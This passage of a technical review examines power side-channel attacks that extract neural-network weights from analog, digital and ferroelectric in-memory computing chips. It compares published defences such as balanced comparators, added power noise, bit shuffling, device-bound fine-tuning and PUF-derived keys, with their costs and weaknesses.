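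Analog noise might slow a solver down, since one incorrect reading could rule out the right key. But the attacker could average repeated readings or allow a margin of error. Fowler, Mohammed and colleagues argue in *A TRAP for SAT* that a circuit programmed at the level of single transistors can resist SAT attacks, which work on logic gates. An analog array also computes below the level of logic gates, but the equation for its column currents is simple and its ADCs produce ordinary digital numbers. Analog computation alone is therefore unlikely to be enough protection.

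### Hiding the power signal

Sapui and Tahoori (2024), in *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators*, examined which part of an analog system most needs protection. In their simulation of a memristive crossbar, correlation power analysis succeeded on the ADCs within 7,000 traces and on the whole system within 8,000, but failed on the crossbar alone even with a million traces.

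The defence protects only the ADCs, which contain comparators, circuits that decide which of two voltages is higher. It adds a second comparator beside each one, with the inputs swapped, so that the pair draws a more even current whatever the result. The protected design resisted an attack using a million traces. It used 50.25% more power, compared with 100% more for duplicating the whole system.

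The crossbar may be less safe than this suggests. The attack predicted power by counting 1s in binary numbers, which suits ADC outputs much better than analog currents. A separate statistical test also found no leak from the crossbar, but Wilhelmstätter and colleagues recovered images from an array's power use, as did *PowerGAN*. Sapui and Tahoori found that cells with a wider gap between high and low resistance leaked more. Since a wider gap makes computation more reliable, designers may have to choose between reliability and secrecy.

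*ARMOR-IMC* tries to hide the power of the whole system. Its simulated array of magnetic cells classifies handwritten digits and uses between 4.60 and 4.68 watts on average, depending on the digit. The study measures leakage as the standard deviation of power across inputs, about 0.059 watts, and compares three responses:

- Moving weights to more reliable parts of the array helped against faults. When 90% of the bits in part of the last layer flipped, accuracy rose from 17% to 34%. It did not change the leakage.
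- Adding exactly enough power to bring every input up to the same total cut the leakage by more than 96%. The circuit would need to know in advance how much power each input uses, and an attacker could average many traces to find the small differences that remain.
- Adding a random amount between 0.2 and 0.4 watts, chosen afresh for each run, increased power use by 6.5%.

*ARMOR-IMC* favours the random method, but an attacker can reduce its noise by averaging too. The added power has a standard deviation of about 0.058 watts. Averaging 100 runs of the same input cuts this to about 0.006 watts, a tenth of the original leakage. Even a single reading may reveal a lot. With the noise on, the reported readings range from 4.79 to 4.97 watts for the digit 0 and from 4.93 to 5.12 watts for the digit 1, so only about a fifth of each range overlaps with the other. The study did not test any of the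 three methods against a power attack.

The crossbar power formula suggests a lower-overhead way to hide weights from someone who can measure only total power. The rows of the two-by-two crossbar have total conductances of 60 and 40 microsiemens. With inputs of 0.2 V on the first row and 0.1 V on the second, the array uses 2.8 microwatts, and swapping the inputs reduces this to 2.2. Adding a 20-microsiemens cell to the second row would make both totals 60, and the array would then use 3.0 microwatts in either case. Averaging measurements would not defeat this defence, because the row totals would no longer contain information about the weights. However, power would still rise with the inputs, so an input picture could still leak. This is an inference from an ideal array, and programming errors would leave small differences between the row totals.

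Writing weights also uses power that depends on the data. In *ProtFe*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulate two ways to protect writes to ferroelectric memory. One adds intermediate steps to each write and leaves the attacker with 21 times as many possible values for a single power trace. The other writes to two halves of the array at once and leaves 33 times as many, for 0.6% more area and 7.1% more energy. A factor of 33 is a modest gain, equivalent to about five extra unknown bits. These defences would matter most on chips that update their weights often.

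### Why digital figures don't carry over

The most detailed cost figures come from digital in-memory computing. *Make it Darker* (Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues, 2026) protects a circuit that adds up one-bit products by counting the 1s. An ordinary counter doesn't change when it receives a 0 and changes one or more bits when it receives a 1, so its power consumption reveals the products. The protected counter always changes exactly one bit. When it receives 0s, it alternates between counting up and down, so these steps cancel out. The circuit also shuffles the order in which the products arrive.

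The researchers measured both versions on an FPGA. They recovered the unprotected circuit's weights after 4,500 traces, but could not recover the protected circuit's weights with a million. For comparison, they estimated the overhead of masking the same circuit.

The same research group gives two more designs in Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2026), *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*. The Balanced Obfuscated-path design is smaller and faster, while the Glitch Aware design protects better against advanced attacks. The table below compares the reported costs of protecting the counter with those of the analog and ferroelectric designs:

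| Defence | Hardware | Extra area | Extra power or energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling and a balanced counter | Digital | 37% | 51.2% |
| Masking the same counter | Digital | 470% | 683% |
| Doubled comparators in the ADCs | Analog, simulated | Not given | 50.25% |
| Random added power | Analog, simulated | Not given | 6.5% |
| Split writing | Ferroelectric memory, simulated | 0.6% | 7.1% |

The percentages have different baselines. Those in the first two rows are relative to a counting circuit of only about 500 square micrometres, so the percentage increase for a whole chip would be smaller. The 6.5% figure is for a system that already uses 4.6 watts to run a very small network.

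The digital defences don't fit an analog array. Shuffling needs a sequence of additions, but an analog column adds all its currents at once. A balanced counter has nothing to replace in the crossbar, although the idea could help in an ADC that counts pulses.

Masking has a deeper problem. To hide a four-bit input $x$, a digital chip can pick a random number $r$ from 0 to 15 and calculate $x + r$, starting again at 0 after 15. The result is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, so it reveals nothing about $x$ to someone who doesn't know $r$. The chip can process $x + r$ and $r$ separately and combine the results at the end.

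Because a crossbar's arithmetic is linear, it could do something similar:

$$G(x + r) - Gr = Gx$$

But voltages do not start again at 0 when they reach a maximum, so an attacker who finds that $x + r$ is 28 knows that $x$ is at least 13. The array also has to compute twice, and subtracting one noisy result from another increases the random noise by a factor of about 1.4. Masking the weights is harder still, because the random numbers would stay the same until the chip rewrote its cells.

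Some hiding methods could disturb an analog result. *Low-Cost Side-Channel Secure Standard 6T-SRAM-Based Memory* describes a fabricated SRAM that randomly varies its electrical impedance, with overheads of 1% in area and less than 5% in speed and power. Ordinary memory can tolerate this variation because it only has to distinguish 0 from 1. In an analog array, changes in impedance could alter the currents or voltages that represent the result.

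Digital defences remain useful for the digital parts of an analog system. *Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications with Input and Model Security* (Ashok et al., 2025) combines protected arithmetic that needs no random bits with local decryption and a key generated by the chip's existing circuits. The decryption and key circuits could protect an analog chip's weights until the chip writes them into the array.

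### Tying a model to one chip

Manufacturers could also use the differences between analog chips to make stolen weights less useful. After programming the weights, they would fine-tune the network on the chip itself so that the weights compensate for that chip's errors. *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune* (2021) proposes this as a defence against attackers who use a model's weights to design adversarial inputs, but it might also discourage copying.

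Suppose one column's ADC reads 10% too low. Fine-tuning would raise the column's weights by about 11% to compensate. If a thief copies those weights to a chip with an accurate ADC, the column's score will be about 11% too high. A score of 7.5 would become 8.3 and could exceed the correct answer's score of 8.0.

The accuracy a thief loses by moving a stolen model to another analog chip depends on how much the chips differ. Training a network to tolerate variation between chips, as Borders and colleagues did, makes the chips easier to produce but also makes a stolen model easier to move. No one seems to have published measurements of the accuracy loss for fine-tuned models moved between fabricated analog chips.

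A thief can also fine-tune stolen weights. Ovy and colleagues list retraining as one way to exploit them, and Qaiss and colleagues found that retraining a partly recovered digital network took much less data than training one from scratch. Moving a complete model to a new chip should take even less data, because the weights are already nearly right.

The protection fails if the attacker copies the chip's behaviour instead of the contents of its cells. Weights calculated from a crossbar's inputs and outputs, as in Lammie and colleagues' full-access test, already include a column's ADC error. In the example, the calculated weights would reflect both the raised cell weights and the low reading, so they would give the correct score in ordinary software.

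Device-bound weights therefore mainly hinder someone who wants to clone the chip cell by cell and has no data for fine-tuning. The manufacturer has to tune every chip separately and repeat the work after each model update, and possibly also as the cells drift.

### Keys from manufacturing differences

Tiny random manufacturing differences between chips can also provide a secret key. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose response to an input, called a challenge, depends on these differences, so two chips with the same design respond differently. A device can regenerate its key from the PUF when needed, so a thief who opens the device while it is off finds no stored key.

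*A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference* (Parrini, Kar and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses a PUF to hide the order of each weight's bits. The defence reorders the bits before loading the weights, and during computation the PUF controls circuits that shift each partial result back to its proper value. The design adds less than 3% to the area and withstood every attack the researchers tried. An eight-bit weight has only 40,320 possible bit orders, so security depends on using different orders in different parts of the array.

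Shao and colleagues use a PUF to share keys safely. Before the device leaves a trusted place, the owner records its responses to many challenges. Later, the owner encrypts the weights with one of these responses and sends the matching challenge instead of the response. The device can reproduce the response from the challenge, but an eavesdropper cannot.

Protecting a key with a physical unclonable function (PUF) fails if the eavesdropper can predict the PUF's responses. Shao and colleagues trained a model that predicted the responses of two older PUF types with more than 85% accuracy. For their own design, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing a single bit at random. A PUF also can't protect the key from malicious software that is allowed to send it challenges and read the responses.

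In *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions*, Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues (2025) made one optical chip work as both an accelerator and an identity token. They used a commercial programmable chip to help correct a signal distorted by 25 kilometres of optical fibre. Interferometers on the chip filter the light, and a small digital network with trained weights completes the correction.

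Slight roughness in the waveguides gives each interferometer an unpredictable phase offset, so the digital weights produced by training depend on both the interferometer and its heater settings. The settings serve as the challenge and the trained weights as the response, which is converted into a 256-bit key.

Because of noise, repeated measurements never give exactly the same key, so the checker accepts a key if few enough bits differ from the expected one. Two unrelated keys should differ in about 128 bits. With three filters and a suitable threshold, the estimated chances of accepting a wrong key and of rejecting the right one were each 2 in 10 million. Both meet the limit of 1 in a million that Sarantoglou and colleagues consider appropriate, but not the 1 in a billion they consider excellent. The chip also did its main job, with error rates low enough for standard error correction.

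The researchers estimated these rates by fitting curves to the data. They made 35,400 comparisons between repeated measurements of the same settings, which is too few to observe an event that happens twice in 10 million. They also used different settings on one chip to stand in for different chips, so the experiment supports the idea that the weights depend on the hardware but does not directly measure how well the method tells separate chips apart. They did not test whether a trained model could predict the responses.

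The design stores the trained weights in the digital part of the system and derives the identity key from them. Anyone who can read those weights and knows the conversion method can calculate the key without copying the chip.
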